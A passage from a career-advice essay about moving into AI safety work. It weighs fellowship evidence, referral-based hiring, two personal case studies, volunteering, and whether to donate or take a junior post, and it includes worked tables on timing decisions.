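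Some evidence suggests that many fellows would have entered the field without a fellowship. In one MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Fewer than half of alumni responded, and those with good news are probably more likely to reply. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has the best-known data across several fellowships, but it covers only alumni who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn.

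Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants just above each programme's cut-off with those just below it, since they should be nearly equal in ability. Programmes already have the application scores and could find most of the outcome data online. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme's main aim is to get people into the field faster, and that choosing fellows at random would waste its mentors' time when AI may advance dangerously within a few years. This is a reasonable objection to a randomised trial, but the proposed study would use past applicants and wouldn't affect admissions.

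Someone who works with another programme, ML4Good, objected that perhaps three people in a cohort of 15 produce most of the benefit, and none of them is near the cut-off. Thomas-Walters, replying to a similar point from another reader, argued that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both may be right. If so, funders could learn from the study whether to add more places, but not whether the whole programme was worthwhile.

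In a voluntary survey by MATS, 32 alumni said better technical or research skills had helped them, 30 cited a stronger résumé, 24 professional contacts and 21 a mentor's reference. An applicant who already has the skills might therefore gain as much from working with a well-known researcher for a few months as from a fellowship.

### Why employers trust people they know

MATS interviewed employers and found that they valued having worked with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Employers can't supervise many juniors, so a bad hire wastes scarce supervision time. An ordinary academic reference is little help because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A reference from a researcher who has supervised 20 people in the field is more useful because they can compare the candidate with the others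 and say, for example, that the candidate is among the best three.

Fellowships work in a similar way. According to MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation was the strongest sign that a mentor would shortlist an applicant.

This makes sense for each employer but is hard on outsiders, who need to have already worked with someone in the field to get work in it. It favours people who live near Berkeley or London and can afford to work for little or nothing. The problem may be worse for generalists, because *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that personal connections are their most promising route into the field. One of its readers added that the few programmes open to people worldwide are mostly for technical applicants.

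Employers could help by offering four-week paid trials, which some interviewees thought would let them assess four or five times as many people as longer placements. Outsiders can look for a small project with someone employers already know. They can also ask a referee from another field to make a specific comparison, such as "the second best of the 14 analysts I have managed". Outsiders can get offers without a referee from an AI safety organisation. The student with three offers had only a professor and a manager from an insurance company as referees.

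### A web designer and a school principal

Marais decided to move into AI safety in late 2025, after an introductory course on effective altruism. Two career-advice services said the field needed people with Marais's skills, though job boards listed few such jobs. The services recommended volunteering and learning more about AI.

Marais interviewed users of AISafety.com and led a redesign of its events page. For a second organisation, Marais redesigned the whole website, built it with an AI coding tool to make it cheaper to host, and set up a database for collecting signatures. Marais also attended a conference in London, rebuilt a portfolio and finished a short course, while doing enough commercial work to pay the bills.

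By June 2026, after six months, this had produced some promising leads but no paid contract. The result met the first half of the table's test, because the organisations valued the work, but not the second, because nobody had yet offered to pay for more. Marais thought getting started took too much effort and had heard rumours of organisations taking advantage of people who would work for nothing. A volunteer can reduce this risk by agreeing at the start how many hours they will give, who will write a reference, and when the organisation will decide about paying them.

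The school principal had run a private school in Abu Dhabi for ten years and then evaluated social programmes in London. In April 2024, the principal gave a short talk about handling conflict at a retreat for consultants. One of the retreat's organisers later became the principal's career coach. In September, the principal ran a meeting on difficult conversations with several coaches at a conference in Berlin. One of those coaches, who either already worked at Successif or joined it later, referred the principal for a job. Successif helps experienced people move into AI safety.

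In between, the principal reviewed two organisations' theories of change for free, coached the director of an AI safety organisation every week, and helped BlueDot check the quality of its teaching. The coaching led to a seat on the organisation's advisory board. It also showed the principal what kind of work they enjoyed, so it was a test of fit as well as a way to meet people.

The principal logged more than 170 steps, including nearly 70 job applications and work tests, most of which were unsuccessful. The principal also discussed founding a charity but didn't pursue it because they needed a steady income sooner. The first job offer, as a research manager at an AI governance think tank, arrived in June 2025, but the principal and the employer agreed that the hours wouldn't suit. The principal became an adviser at Successif a month later, 15 months after the talk.

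Copying either person's steps won't necessarily produce the same result. If 100 people each volunteer, give talks and send 70 applications, and only the ten who find jobs write about it, readers will think the method works every time. The principal also warned about this, and admitted that the path seemed more inevitable in hindsight than it had felt. *Not knowing how this ends* helps correct this impression because its author was still looking for a job while writing it, after leaving a 20-year career in aviation in September 2025 without another job.

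It's also impossible to tell from the two accounts which steps mattered. The principal's referral came from a contact, which fits what employers say about hiring, but someone with less experience leading people might have met the same coach and gained nothing from it.

### When no good job is open

In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky advises people to wait for a great fit, building skills outside AI in the meantime, rather than rush into a job that fits them only moderately well. He also recommends saving money and preparing family and friends, so that it is easier to change jobs later.

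People can often build much of the career capital they need, meaning skills, contacts, reputation and savings, in their current job. For example, a hospital IT manager could volunteer to lead the purchase of an AI system and learn how to question a supplier about tests. Respondents to the 80,000 Hours survey also recommended start-ups as a place to learn operations or engineering and get used to working fast.

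Some useful work fits around another job. Karnofsky thinks joining the board of an important organisation is one of the best part-time ways to help, provided the person first learns about the risks. An accountant who can't find a full-time post could become treasurer of a small charity, which would show the director how good they are. People who want to try research can apply to SPAR, which is online. Most programmes recruit once or twice a year, so cleverhack recommends filling in their expression-of-interest forms between rounds.

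Earning to give is another way to help without being hired in the field. In the comments on *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, one reader thought a 57-year-old with decades of industry experience was a perfect candidate for it. Another pointed out that this person had been ready to retire and kept working only out of worry about AI, and thought the field had too few experienced leaders. Donating seems best for people with high salaries and skills that are in little demand in the field, and neither was clearly true of this person.

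### Whether the field needs another $30,000

There may soon be far more money for AI safety. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The head of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

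Much of this will go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) also commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to shareholders' approval. But the example it gives is helping workers displaced by AI, and the fund can't use the shares for lobbying or political donations.

Coefficient planned to spend over $1 billion on AI safety in 2026, so $30,000 would add 0.003%. A small donor can do more for projects that Coefficient doesn't support. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that well over half the field's donations come from Coefficient, which rules out whole groups of projects. According to Thomas-Walters, AI Safety Camp, an online research programme, has run on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder. A $30,000 donation would cover between a tenth and half of a year's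 budget, though the donor should first find out why larger funders said no.

To compare the donation with a junior job, suppose that employing a junior person for a year costs $150,000 and produces one unit of work. A $30,000 donation then pays for a fifth of a unit.

| Choice | Extra work in a year |
|---|---|
| Donate to a project that has a 75% chance of getting the money elsewhere | 0.05 |
| Donate to a project that nobody else will fund | 0.2 |
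| Take a post when the runner-up is 95% as good | 0.05 |
| Take a post when the runner-up is two-thirds as good | 0.33 |
| Take a post that would otherwise stay empty | 1 |

Someone who gives up a donation worth 20% as much as their work in the post that year does more good by taking the post only if the runner-up would be less than 80% as good. With hundreds of applicants, the runner-up is probably better than that. The donor could therefore do more good than the junior employee, but only if they find a neglected project as useful as the employee's.

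The calculation leaves out what the employee learns. Someone who can supervise others after three years will contribute much more than they did as a junior, while a donor's tenth gift does no more than the first unless they get better at choosing where to give. A person with a good chance of becoming a manager should therefore lean towards taking the job, and someone who wants it mainly to feel useful should lean towards donating.

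Timing matters for donors too. In 2023 Karnofsky thought there were few obvious places to donate and considered putting money into investments that would grow if AI became much more capable. That looks less attractive now, because the investments would do well just when Anthropic's founders and employees had the most to give. Stan points out that funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. For instance, Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Savings that don't depend on AI companies would be worth most to the field if those companies' shares collapsed. Donors with no reason to save for a collapse could give before the spring, while money is still relatively scarce.

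### How long to wait

Karnofsky's advice to wait for a great fit is weaker if the decisive events are only a few years away. In this invented example, a person can take a mediocre job worth 5 units a year now, or wait a year for a better one worth 8. In the last column, the better job has only a 50% chance of appearing, and the person takes the mediocre one if it doesn't.

| Years in which the work still matters | Take the mediocre job now | Wait, and the better job is certain | Wait, and the better job has a 50% chance |
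|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 | 25 | 32 | 26 |
| 10 | 50 | 72 | 58.5 |

Waiting is clearly better with ten years left, even if the better job is uncertain, but worse with two years left, even if the job is guaranteed. Doing something useful in the meantime makes waiting more attractive. If the person's donations or part-time work are worth 2 units during the year, waiting for an uncertain job breaks even with three years left, at 15 units.

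The table assumes that the mediocre job will stay available, which is doubtful for junior technical researchers because employers expect to need fewer of them within two to five years. It also assumes that taking the mediocre job means giving up the better one. This is often false, since people can keep applying after they start work, and a year in the mediocre job might get them the reference they lack. But these reasons for taking the mediocre job don't apply if it does harm, because a short deadline leaves less time to undo the harm.

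Short timelines are also no reason to work every waking hour. Karnofsky has seen people give up holidays because they see this as the most important time in history, and he thinks doing so damages their judgement as well as their health. His advice is "jog, don't sprint". Someone who decides to wait could spend six months applying for perhaps five jobs that fit well and finishing one project that somebody in the field has agreed to read. If they have no offer by then, they can take the best harmless job available or focus on donating, and look again when the next round of programmes opens.
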